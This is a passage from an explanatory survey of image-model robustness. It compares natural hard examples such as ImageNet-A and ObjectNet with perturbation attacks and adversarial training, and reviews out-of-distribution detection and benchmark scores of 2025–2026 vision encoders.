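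The choice of score also matters. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) reports the probability that a random known image scores higher than a random NINCO image, so chance is 50%. In one of its comparisons, the energy score reached 64.1% and maximum softmax probability reached 81.1%. Adding the paper's own signal raised these results to 80.3% and 85.8%, respectively.

### Giving an image-text encoder more names

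An image-text encoder can also act as a detector. The simplest method, maximum concept matching, compares the picture with the known class names and uses the highest softmax probability as its confidence, so it has the same weakness as an ordinary classifier. If the dinosaur picture has a similarity of 0.25 to "triceratops" and 0.15 to each of the other 199 names, the confidence with CLIP's usual scale of 100 is again 99.1%.

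NegLabel, a newer method, adds names from outside the known classes and measures how much of the total falls on the known ones. If $u$ is the image vector, $v_c$ are the vectors of the known names and $w_m$ those of the extra names, then

$$q_{\text{Neg}}(x) = \frac{\sum_c e^{100\cos(u,v_c)}}{\sum_c e^{100\cos(u,v_c)} + \sum_m e^{100\cos(u,w_m)}}$$

If the extra names include "tyrannosaurus", with a similarity of 0.29, the score drops to 1.8%. If the closest extra name is "crocodile", with a similarity of 0.20, the score stays at 99.3% and the detector accepts the picture. The extra names therefore need to include one close to the unknown object.

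Rozumnyi and colleagues compared several lists of extra names. The table gives the false acceptance rate, averaged over eight encoders.

| Extra names | ImageNet-O | NINCO | Fi-ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (maximum concept matching) | 60.8% | 60.9% | 79.7% |
| 5,000 WordNet entries unlike the known classes | 57.6% | 44.9% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.4's suggestions, 20 lookalikes per known class | 53.4% | 50.4% | 58.6% |
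| Both lists | 47.6% | 40.7% | 58.8% |
| The correct names of the unknown objects | 19.0% | 5.3% | 13.8% |

The last row shows that these encoders can usually separate the unknown objects from the known ones when given the right names. This isn't a practical way to detect unknown objects, since nobody can list them all in advance. The best result on Fi-ImageNet-1k without those names was 51.2%, from the encoder SigLIP2-g.

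### What "unknown" means for a model trained on the web

For a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet-1K, *Tyrannosaurus rex* is missing from both the training labels and the list of possible answers. CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images, which very probably include some of the animal. It is outside CLIP's classes only because the user has left its name off the list of possible answers.

The pretrained ViT-B accepted nearly all the Galápagos fur seals in NINCO as known objects. A similar transformer that could choose among all the ImageNet-21K classes, which include "fur seal", labelled 92% of the same pictures correctly, so the difficulty lay largely in the classes available to the model.

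Having seen a class before doesn't seem to be the main reason pretraining helps, however. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet-21K improved detection about as much for NINCO classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K as for those that don't. Better features in general may matter more.

For web-trained models, these datasets mainly test whether a model can detect that none of the offered names fits. This ability is useful in, for example, a program that sorts wildlife photographs into a fixed list of species and has to set aside pictures of other animals. Detecting that an object is unlike anything in the training data is a different ability. To test it, researchers would need to know what the training data contain, or use objects that didn't exist when the data were collected.

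*Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero, 2026) lists ImageNet-O as an ordinary recognition task with 200 classes and scores it by accuracy. High accuracy on that task doesn't mean that a model can detect unknown objects.

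## How do natural hard examples differ from perturbation attacks?

Perturbation attacks and natural hard examples both expose errors that people wouldn't make, but finding them means solving different search problems. In a perturbation attack, the attacker starts with an image $x$ whose correct label is $y$ and looks for the small change $\delta$ that makes the model's loss $L$ as large as possible:

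$$\delta_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

The norm $\lVert\delta\rVert_p$ measures the size of the change, and $\epsilon$ is the largest size allowed. Research on photographs mostly uses the maximum norm ($p=\infty$), which is the largest change to any single colour value. With $p=2$, the norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change.

A standard way to find $\delta$ is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats this step:

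$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\Big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta L(f(x+\delta),y)\big)\Big)$$

Each step moves every colour value by $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss, and the clipping keeps the total change within the limit.

To find natural hard examples, a researcher instead takes a pool $P$ of labelled real images and keeps the errors:

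$$H = \{(x,y)\in P : f(x)\neq y\}$$

A researcher can't follow a gradient from one photograph in the pool to a harder one, so they have to run the model on each photograph. People then remove the images they themselves can't recognise.

### How small is a change of 4/255?

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has $224 \times 224 \times 3 = 150{,}528$ values. Computers usually store each one as a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 puts them on a scale from 0 to 1. If an attacker changes every value by the full 4/255, the Euclidean length of the change is

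$$\frac{4}{255}\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 6.1$$

Two unrelated photographs are much further apart. Suppose the values at each position have a standard deviation of 0.25 across photographs. Two independent values then typically differ by $0.25\sqrt{2} \approx 0.35$, and the distance between the photographs is about $0.35 \times 388$, or 137. That is more than 20 times the longest change the attacker can make.

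Such a small change can still cause an error because its effects add up. Suppose the correct class's lead over another class depends on each colour value with a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can reduce the lead by $150{,}528 \times 0.001 \times 4/255 \approx 2.4$. The effects of same-sized changes in random directions mostly cancel out, and typically move the lead by only 0.006. Real networks aren't linear, but over such short distances many are close enough to linear for this to work.

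These norms are a poor measure of what people see. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that shifting a picture by one pixel is hardly noticeable but changes most images a lot by any of these norms. In Goodfellow's *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), small images of a handwritten "4" and "9" were only 2.83 apart in Euclidean distance, while a "4" with random noise was 4.8 from the original.

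Goodfellow explains that the limit on perturbation size exists so that researchers can score a model automatically. If a change is too small to alter the correct answer, the original label still applies and nobody has to look at the new image. Goodfellow therefore calls norm-limited attacks a "toy game", useful for basic research but not a model of real threats.

### Comparing the two kinds of error

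| | Perturbation attack | Natural hard example |
|---|---|---|
| What the searcher needs | The model's gradients, its answers to many queries, or a similar model | A pool of labelled images and a model's answers |
| Where the errors are | Very close to almost every image | Only in some images |
| What a defence must guarantee | The right answer for every change within the limit | The right answer for every image that people can recognise |

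An attacker may not need difficult photographs. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", which submits ordinary, unchanged images until the model gets one wrong. If the error rate is $e$, this takes $1/e$ attempts on average. A ResNet-50 that misclassifies 24% of ImageNet's photographs would take about four attempts to fool. The attacker can then keep reusing that image.

Perturbation errors are far more common than natural ones, in that a small change to nearly any image can cause one. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, tested the CLIP model ViT-B/32 on ImageNet. Its accuracy fell from 59.75% to 1.14% when PGD changed each colour value by at most 1/255, so the attack succeeded on 98% of the images the model had got right. In contrast, only 2.3% of ordinary photographs passed Guo's version of the ImageNet-A filter.

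Both kinds of error transfer to other models, though not always. Hendrycks and colleagues cite earlier research in which most perturbations computed for one model fooled only models of the same family, whereas their photographs fooled every family they tested. But an attacker can improve transfer by computing one perturbation against several models at once. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues (2016), which Goodfellow reproduces, perturbations computed against four networks reduced a fifth network's accuracy to between 0% and 6%. Their typical size was about 17/255, much larger than 4/255. Natural hard examples don't always transfer either, since stronger models classify many of them correctly.

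A guarantee against perturbations can be stated precisely but is hard to check. Finding the worst change within the limit is computationally intractable in general, so researchers rely on attacks that may miss it. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that later attacks showed to be weaker than first reported. For natural images, no formula defines the set of all recognisable pictures, and people have to supply the correct labels.

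### Attackers who can choose the picture

Gilmer and colleagues argue that research on defences should start from what real attackers can do. They distinguish five kinds of input that an attacker might submit:

- a given image with a change that nobody can detect
- a given image with any change that preserves its content, such as a pirated broadcast that viewers can still follow after cropping
- any input that looks genuine to an onlooker
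- any input with the required content, such as an advertisement in a spam email
- any input at all.

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" found no convincing real case in which the change to an input had to be undetectable. In the usual example, an attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign could knock the sign over instead of subtly altering it.

An attacker who can choose the picture can use natural hard examples. Gilmer and colleagues found people doing this for fun on Twitter with Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog. Some of the pictures that fooled it were plain photographs of things like a granola bar or a traffic cone.

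Gilmer and colleagues conclude that a defence makes a system less secure if it increases errors on ordinary test images, because it makes the test set attack easier. Goodfellow, who is one of the authors, disagrees in the same paper. For security, Goodfellow thinks it matters more how easily an attacker can find an error, repeat it and use it against other models. Whether a defence is worthwhile then depends on how often attacks occur. If it lowers ordinary accuracy by $c$ points and raises accuracy under attack by $r$ points, and all errors are equally costly, it pays off when the share of attacked inputs exceeds

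$$\frac{c}{c+r}$$

For one ImageNet defence, the break-even point was 7.1%.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest with no limit on how much attackers can change an image. A defender submits a model that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers can inspect the model's code and weights, then submit any picture, including an unmodified photograph. They win if human judges unanimously agree that it shows a bird and the model confidently answers "bicycle", or the reverse. To prevent a model from always abstaining, the rules require it to classify at least 80% of a set of ordinary pictures correctly. The main prize was for the first defence to survive 90 days.

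Letting the model abstain makes the guarantee more realistic, because the model only has to avoid confident mistakes. But it must avoid them on every clear picture of a bird or bicycle, however unusual, so even this two-class task is much broader than resisting perturbations of 4/255.

### Is "adversarial" the right word?

OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) defines adversarial examples as inputs that an attacker intentionally designs to make a model fail. Goodfellow, who coined the term and helped write this definition, stresses that the definition doesn't require a small change, or any change at all. One example is a phone photograph Goodfellow took of an apple in a mesh bag to fool a model, which labelled it only "material". Goodfellow's family could tell that it was fruit, and their best guess was an apple.

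By this definition, the images in ImageNet-A can reasonably be called adversarial, because Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately selected unaltered photographs for the errors they caused. The definition requires an attacker to intend errors, not to succeed in causing them, so it still makes sense to report how often other models classify the images correctly.

The argument against calling these images "adversarial" is that choosing a photograph isn't the same as designing one. The person who photographed a dragonfly for iNaturalist had no model in mind, and the same picture would count as adversarial or not depending on who submitted it. The word fits ObjectNet and ImageNet-R even less well, because their creators didn't select images by a model's errors. It also suggests that defences against perturbations should help with these images, but they often don't. "Natural hard example" avoids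 that suggestion and covers all of these datasets.

### Adversarial training can make natural errors worse

Adversarial training is the standard defence against perturbations. It adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss on the worst change the attacker can find:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

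Hendrycks and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 with adversarial training scored 1.68% on ImageNet-A, compared with 2.17% for an ordinary one. This is weak evidence that adversarial training does harm, because the difference is about 37 of the 7,500 photographs and both scores are close to zero. But training the network to resist perturbations gave it no useful protection against these images.

Results for CLIP are clearer because its scores start much higher. Xing and colleagues compared the original ViT-B/32 with two versions that had received further adversarial training. PMG-AFT was trained on labelled ImageNet photographs, and their own method, AdvFLYP, on a million image-text pairs from the web. AdvFLYP perturbs the images to maximise CLIP's contrastive loss, then trains the image network to match the perturbed images with their texts. Both methods penalise the model for departing too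 far from the original. In the table, "attacked" means PGD with a limit of 1/255.

| Test set | CLIP | CLIP, attacked | PMG-AFT | PMG-AFT, attacked | AdvFLYP | AdvFLYP, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.75% | 1.14% | 61.74% | 39.42% | 52.43% | 31.15% |
| ImageNet-R | 65.10% | 6.32% | 59.94% | 40.95% | 60.40% | 42.45% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 39.47% | 5.08% | 36.91% | 25.07% | 37.07% | 25.36% |
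| ObjectNet | 33.28% | 0.12% | 21.47% | 9.61% | 22.36% | 10.72% |
| ImageNet-A | 29.71% | 0.09% | 12.32% | 3.01% | 13.32% | 4.04% |

The original CLIP recognises renditions much better than an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 does, but tiny adversarial changes to the images remove nearly all of that accuracy. Adversarial training restores much of it under attack but lowers accuracy on unmodified images by two to five points for renditions, about 11 for ObjectNet and more than 16 for ImageNet-A.

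PMG-AFT improved by two points on ordinary ImageNet images, so a general loss of accuracy can't explain its result. Training on ImageNet may have made it more specialised in that kind of photograph, even without the perturbations. AdvFLYP avoids this problem because it was trained on web images, but it still loses 16 points on ImageNet-A. To separate the effect of the perturbations from that of further training, researchers would need a third model trained on the same web images without perturbations.

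The protection also weakens quickly when perturbations are larger than those used in training. AdvFLYP averaged 38.39% accuracy across 14 other datasets and three attacks at a perturbation size of 1/255, but only 5.93% at 4/255.

Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (April 2026), an audit of 22 models. Adversarially trained versions of CLIP performed about as well as standard CLIP on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but worse on ImageNet-A, where they scored 34.17%. SigLIP2, a newer family of image-text encoders, did best overall. The audit compares families whose members differ in more than their training, so it is weaker evidence about cause than the comparison by Xing and colleagues, who started from the same model each time.

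### More data or a larger model?

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on more data makes models harder to fool, using 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The tests used the renditions in ImageNet-R and visible changes with no norm limit, such as altered colours, overlaid geometric patterns, pasted objects and artificial corruptions. The results therefore don't show how the models would respond to changes of 4/255.

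The measure was the attack success rate, the share of initially correct answers that become wrong. For ImageNet-R, which has no matching originals, they estimated it from the drop in accuracy. On average, the rate was 3.2 points lower for every tenfold increase in training images. But larger datasets usually go with larger models, so they also fitted both factors together:

$$\text{success rate} = 137.67 - 0.46\log_{10}(\text{images}) - 12.53\log_{10}(\text{parameters})$$

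By this estimate, increasing the training set from 1.2 million to 22 billion images lowers the attack success rate by only two points if the model stays the same size. Using a model with ten times as many parameters lowers it by 12.5 points. The formula doesn't account for data quality, which seems to matter a great deal. Attacks on the most robust model, DINOv2-G, succeeded 10.3% of the time after it was trained on 142 million carefully selected images. The best SigLIP models were nearly as robust, but they were trained on about 155 times as many images.

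Zimmerli and colleagues also trained ResNet-50s on pictures overlaid with geometric patterns. The networks generalised to new shapes and rotations of the patterns, but not to new colours. As with CLIP, training against one kind of change gave little protection against another.

### Predictive but fragile features

Why do tiny changes work at all? Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that images contain real patterns that predict the class but are too faint for people to notice. For two classes with labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, they define a feature as a function $f$ that turns an image into a number. It is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst allowed change:

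$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Here $\Delta$ is the set of allowed changes. A feature that meets only the left-hand condition is useful but fragile. Ordinary training rewards it anyway, and an attacker can then reverse it with a small change.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image until a standard network assigned it to another class, then changed the label to that class. A picture of a dog might now have the label "cat" while still looking like a dog. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups ImageNet photographs into a few broad classes.

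| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a fixed class, such as every dog towards "cat" | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Nearly all the labels in the last two rows look wrong to a person. The network could learn to classify real images only because the perturbations contained patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of the new class. The last row is especially strong evidence of this, because a network that learned the visible features would have labeled every real dog a cat.

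In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust network. Fragile features can also explain why perturbations computed for one network often fool others, since different networks trained on similar images will learn many of the same features. Among five architectures, those that learned more from the perturbed images were also easier to fool with perturbations computed for the original network.

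Later papers dispute how general and how useful these features are. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates perturbations that use them from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues accept that these bugs exist. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) sets a stricter test. If fragile features were as useful as ordinary ones, a model should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many fragile features may be small parts of meaningful features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

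The account extends only partly to natural errors. As with shortcuts, the model uses whatever predicts the label, whether or not people would. But many cues behind natural errors are not fragile in this sense. A change of 4/255 can't remove a hummingbird feeder from a photograph, so a feature that detects feeders could count as robustly useful and still mislead the model when there is no bird. It would become fragile only if the set of allowed changes $\Delta$ also included changes such as replacing the background.

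Adversarial training doesn't fix natural errors, partly because it discourages reliance on features that small changes can reverse but not on large spurious cues. It may even increase reliance on those cues. It could also suppress fine detail that helps models recognise small or partly hidden objects. That would fit the large drops in accuracy on ImageNet-A, though none of these experiments tests that explanation directly.

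### Written labels on objects

A written label can make CLIP misclassify the object it is attached to, as when a picture of a cat includes the word "dog". Such images share features with both natural hard examples and perturbation attacks. A photograph of an object with a paper label stuck on it is unmodified, and people still recognise the object. But if someone chose the word to fool the model, the photograph is an attack in Goodfellow's sense. A reused jar with its old label could cause the same error without an attacker.

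Adding a written label changes a picture far more than a norm-limited attack allows. If the label covers 5% of a 224 by 224 picture and changes the values there by 0.5 on average, the change has a Euclidean length of at least 43, about seven times the maximum when each value can change by at most 4/255. The attacker doesn't need gradients, only a word that the model is likely to associate with another class.

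Jia and colleagues used RTA-100, a set of 1,000 photographs of objects from 100 categories with misleading printed or handwritten labels. The CLIP models with adversarial training scored 31.6%, again lower than standard CLIP. Heatmaps showed CLIP's responses shifting from the object to the text, which the researchers attribute to training on web images.

Jia and colleagues also switched off the attention heads in CLIP's image network one at a time. Attention heads are parts of a transformer layer that each compute their own set of self-attention weights. Certain heads responded especially strongly to the writing in images with misleading text, but the researchers found no consistent pattern like this for ImageNet-A. Switching off a few heads might therefore reduce errors caused by misleading text, but is unlikely to help much with ImageNet-A's photographs.

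## How far has web-scale pretraining closed the gaps?

In 2021, Radford and colleagues compared their best CLIP model with ResNet-101, a convolutional network with 101 layers. ResNet-101 had learned from ImageNet-1K's labelled photographs, whereas CLIP had learned from captioned web images and classified zero-shot. Both classified 76.2% of ImageNet's validation photographs correctly, but their accuracy differed widely on harder images.

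| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP ViT-L/14 (2021) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | 74.4 |

CLIP's lead on ImageNet-A is inflated because Hendrycks and colleagues chose the photographs to fool a ResNet. The other sets were not filtered with a model, and CLIP still led by at least 35 points on three of them.

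Radford and colleagues then trained a new final layer on CLIP's features, using ImageNet's labelled photographs. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but it fell on four of the harder sets, by 1.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on ImageNet-R. The only other large gain was on ImageNet-V2, whose photographs were collected in nearly the same way as ImageNet's. So better accuracy on ImageNet didn't guarantee better accuracy on hard images, even for a model that already did well on them.

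### Scores in 2026

Newer encoders score well above these results. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced PE-core-G and compared it with other encoders, including Google's SigLIP 2. Zhang and colleagues introduced MoE-ViE-H in August 2026. The table gives zero-shot scores, with ObjectNet limited to the 113 classes it shares with ImageNet-1K.

| Encoder | Year | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
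|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 2021 | 76.2% | 77.1% | 88.9% | 60.2% | 72.3% |
| CoCa, a Google model | 2022 | 86.3% | 90.2% | 96.5% | 77.6% | 82.7% |
| SigLIP 2 g-opt | 2025 | 85.0% | 90.5% | 96.6% | 77.4% | 88.0% |
| PE-core-G | 2025 | 85.4% | 92.6% | 96.5% | 76.5% | 88.2% |
| MoE-ViE-H | 2026 | 85.1% | 93.2% | 96.2% | – | 87.0% |

Small differences in this table may come from the test procedure. Zhang and colleagues ran each test with and without cropping the pictures to the centre and reported the higher score, which slightly favours the model. The wording of the text prompts also affects scores. Xing and colleagues put "This is a sketch of a" before each class name for ImageNet-Sketch and "This is an artistic rendering of" for ImageNet-R, so the prompts gave the model information about the medium. Radford and colleagues gained 2.3 points on ObjectNet just by using that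 dataset's own class names instead of ImageNet's.

### Why scores on ImageNet-A can be higher than on ImageNet

MoE-ViE-H is eight percentage points more accurate on ImageNet-A, a set of deliberately difficult photographs, than on ordinary ImageNet images. This is mainly because ImageNet-A has only 200 classes, most of them easy to tell apart, while ImageNet has 1,000, including many similar breeds of dog.

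A shorter list can only help. Suppose that a model gives a photograph of a Rottweiler its highest score for a similar breed that isn't among the 200 classes. With the shorter list that answer is unavailable, and "Rottweiler" may win. For photographs of the 200 classes, the accuracy $a$ with each list is related by

$$a_{200} = a_{1000} + P(\text{wrong among 1,000, but right among the 200})$$

The last term can't be negative, and it is large when a class has many lookalikes outside the 200. The choice of classes also matters, because some are easier than others even with the full list. A standard ResNet-50 scores about 76% on all of ImageNet but 92.1% on ordinary photographs of ImageNet-R's 200 classes.

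Wrong labels also lower scores on ImageNet. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2026) tested several models on the original validation labels and on ImageNet-ReaL, a relabelled version. PE-core-G scored 89.3% on the original labels and 90.4% on ReaL, while SigLIP 2 scored 89.1% and 90.5%. These scores are higher than those in the table above because Siméoni and colleagues trained a final layer on ImageNet. By this measure, wrong labels lower scores by one or two points, much less than changing the classes can.

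Scores on ImageNet-A should therefore be compared with scores on ordinary images of the same 200 classes. Even if we don't know a model's score on those images, it can't be higher than 100%, so the accuracy lost on ImageNet-A can't exceed the gap between the model's score there and 100%. For MoE-ViE-H, that gap is 6.8 points. The next table applies the same reasoning to the other sets, using the best recent encoder for each. ImageNet-Sketch has all 1,000 classes, so its scores are directly comparable with ImageNet scores.

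| Test set | Drop for earlier ImageNet-trained models | Drop for the best recent encoder |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | About 90 points (ResNet-50) | At most 6.8 points (MoE-ViE-H) |
| ImageNet-R | 56 points (ResNet-50) | At most 3.4 points (SigLIP 2) |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 53 points (ResNet-50) | 7.6 points (SigLIP 2) |
| ObjectNet | 40 to 45 points (six models) | At most 11.8 points (PE-core-G) |

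All three of the large encoders from 2025 and 2026 also exceed the 90% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for people on ImageNet-A. This is weak evidence that the models see better than people do, because the estimate is for a group of graduate students, and some of their errors may have come from wrong labels or from not knowing an animal's name. People are still ahead on ObjectNet, where they named objects with about 95% accuracy in Barbu and colleagues' preliminary test, compared with 88.2% for PE-core-G.

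### Model size and input resolution

Small encoders still make many mistakes on ImageNet-A, even after training on billions of images. The next table shows smaller members of the same three families, along with EVA 18B, a much larger encoder. The parameter counts include only the parameters that the image network uses for each part of a picture.

| Encoder | Parameters | Input side in pixels | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
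|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 B | 0.1 billion | 224 | 78.2% | 55.0% | 91.7% | 73.6% |
| PE-core-B | 0.1 billion | 224 | 78.4% | 62.4% | 88.7% | 71.9% |
| MoE-ViE-B | 0.1 billion | 224 | 79.3% | 68.0% | 89.9% | 74.4% |
| SigLIP 2 L | 0.3 billion | 384 | 83.1% | 84.3% | 95.7% | 84.4% |
| PE-core-L | 0.3 billion | 336 | 83.5% | 89.0% | 95.2% | 84.7% |
| MoE-ViE-L | 0.3 billion | 384 | 83.6% | 89.2% | 95.4% | 85.0% |
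| EVA 18B | 17.5 billion | 224 | 83.8% | 87.3% | 95.7% | 82.2% |
| EVA 18B | 17.5 billion | 336 | 83.9% | 88.9% | 95.6% | 83.6% |

Between PE-core-B and PE-core-G, accuracy rises by 7.0 points on ImageNet, 16.3 on ObjectNet and 30.2 on ImageNet-A. PE-core-G has about 20 times as many parameters, and its input images are twice as wide and twice as high, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of model size from that of input resolution.

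The two rows for EVA 18B give some idea of how much resolution alone matters. Larger pictures added 1.6 points on ImageNet-A and 1.4 on ObjectNet, but almost nothing on ImageNet and ImageNet-R. This makes sense if the object is often small in the frame, as Li and colleagues found for many ImageNet-A photographs. The effect may be larger for weaker models, which have more errors to correct.

Zhang and colleagues compared a ViT-B/32 with a ViT-L/16, which has about three times as many parameters, using the same training data and input resolution. The larger model was 12.2 points more accurate on ImageNet (79.7% against 67.5%) and 44.6 points more accurate on ImageNet-A (72.4% against 27.8%). Not all of this improvement comes from the extra parameters, because the larger model also divides each picture into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, instead of 49 patches of 32 by 32.

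Their own design separates these factors better. It is a mixture of experts, in which a set of 32 small networks replaces one large network in nearly every layer, and a router sends each patch to only a few of them. The model can therefore have many more parameters without using more of them on each patch. With the patch size unchanged, the design raised the ViT-B/32's accuracy from 67.5% to 72.9% on ImageNet and from 27.8% to 40.4% on ImageNet-A. For the ViT-L/16, the gain on ImageNet-A was only 3.0 points.

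Size alone isn't enough, however. PE-core-L has less than a fiftieth of EVA 18B's parameters, yet at the same resolution it scores 0.1 points higher on ImageNet-A and 1.1 points higher on ObjectNet. One reason is that after PE-core-L's initial training, Bolya and colleagues trained it further to match the pattern of similarities between images and texts produced by a stronger model, PE-core-G.

### Better training on the same images

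Bolya and colleagues also measured how much a model can improve without new data. They started with a standard CLIP recipe for a ViT-L/14 and kept both the 2.3 billion image-text pairs and the computing budget fixed. They then changed one part of the recipe after another, keeping each earlier change:

1. They began training on small pictures, 98 pixels wide, and increased the size in stages. This halved the computation with no loss of accuracy.
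2. They spent the savings on batches of 64,000 pairs instead of 32,000. A larger batch is more likely to contain similar pairs, which the model has to tell apart.
3. They switched to LAMB, a training algorithm that stays stable with large batches and allows larger steps.
4. They added a final stage with pictures 336 pixels wide and shortened the other stages to pay for it.
5. They added rotary position embedding, which rotates the vectors that self-attention compares by angles that depend on the patches' positions. This helps a model cope with picture sizes it has rarely seen.
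6. They added attention pooling, a block that learns how to weight the patches when it combines them into the image vector.
7. They varied the training images more, with heavy random cropping, changes in brightness and colour saturation, and mirroring.
8. They hid parts of some images and trained the model to produce the same features for the hidden patches as it does when it sees the whole image.

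For each change, Bolya and colleagues report the gain on ImageNet and on an average of six test sets. That average includes ImageNet itself, along with ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, so it understates the gain on the other five. If ImageNet accuracy rises by $g$ points and the average by $m$, the other five rise on average by

$$\frac{6m - g}{5}$$

The last column of the table comes from this formula.

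| Change | ImageNet | Average of six sets | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | +0.6 | +1.1 | +1.2 |
| LAMB with larger steps | +0.4 | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| Final stage at 336 pixels | +0.5 | +1.4 | +1.6 |
| Rotary position embedding | +0.3 | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| Attention pooling | +0.3 | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| All five | +2.1 | +5.0 | +5.6 |

The more varied training images raised the average across six test sets by another 0.7 points and the ObjectNet score by 2.4 points. Bolya and colleagues say varying the brightness and saturation of the training images helps with pictures taken in low light.

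Bolya and colleagues conclude that ImageNet accuracy depends more on data, while accuracy across the harder sets can improve with better training. Their experiment supports the claim about training but can't test the claim about data, because they held the data constant. The gains on the hard sets were larger partly because the starting model scored much lower on them. Removing a tenth of a model's errors adds two points to a score of 80% but four points to a score of 60%.

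The individual rows also need to be interpreted with some caution. Doubling the batch size doubled the number of examples the model processed, from 12 billion to 24 billion, so it saw each image about ten times instead of five. The benefit of each change may also depend on the changes made before it.

For the final PE-core-G, Bolya and colleagues increased the data to 5.4 billion pairs, then trained the model briefly on 22 million videos with machine-written captions. This last stage, which also included some further training on images, helped most with difficult photographs, raising accuracy by 1.4 points on ImageNet-A and about 1.1 on ObjectNet, but by only 0.2 on ImageNet.

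### DINOv3, a model trained without captions

DINOv3 reaches similar accuracy on ObjectNet without learning from captions. It is a self-supervised model, trained largely by matching different crops of the same picture, much like the methods Ryali and colleagues studied. Its largest version has seven billion parameters. Siméoni and colleagues trained it mostly on images from a large, carefully selected collection, and added some from ImageNet-1K.

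A model trained this way can't match pictures with class names, so Siméoni and colleagues left the network unchanged and trained a linear probe on ImageNet's labelled photographs. The probe is a single final layer that turns the network's features into scores for the 1,000 classes. They did the same for PE-core-G, so the two models can be compared directly.

| Test set | PE-core-G, zero-shot | PE-core-G, linear probe | DINOv3, linear probe |
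|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 85.4% | 89.3% | 88.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 92.6% | 89.0% | 86.9% |
| ImageNet-R | 96.5% | 92.2% | 91.1% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 76.5% | 71.9% | 71.3% |
| ObjectNet | 88.2% | 80.2% | 79.0% |

DINOv3 scores 79.0% on ObjectNet with a probe as its final layer, 1.2 points below PE-core-G with the same kind of probe and slightly above SigLIP 2's 78.6%. Comparing it with PE-core-G's zero-shot score of 88.2% would be misleading, because the probe seems to lower accuracy on ObjectNet. With the probe, PE-core-G gained 3.9 points on ImageNet but lost 8.0 on ObjectNet, the same pattern Radford and colleagues found with CLIP. Some of PE-core-G's loss may come from other differences between the two studies' test procedures.

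Captions are thus not necessary for high accuracy on these sets. They are also not sufficient, since *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) found no benefit from adding them to ImageNet photographs.

Other self-supervised models do much worse than DINOv3. DINOv2, its predecessor, scored 66.4% on ObjectNet. Web-DINO, which has seven billion parameters like DINOv3 but learned from web images that were not carefully selected, scored 69.7% on ObjectNet and 71.6% on ImageNet-A. This suggests that image selection matters, although the training methods also differ.

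### Which test sets still separate the leading models?

Scores on ImageNet-R no longer differ much between recent models. The three large encoders from 2025 and 2026 score between 96.2% and 96.6%, and CoCa had already reached 96.5% in 2022. Even the 0.3-billion-parameter models in the table above score at least 95.2%.

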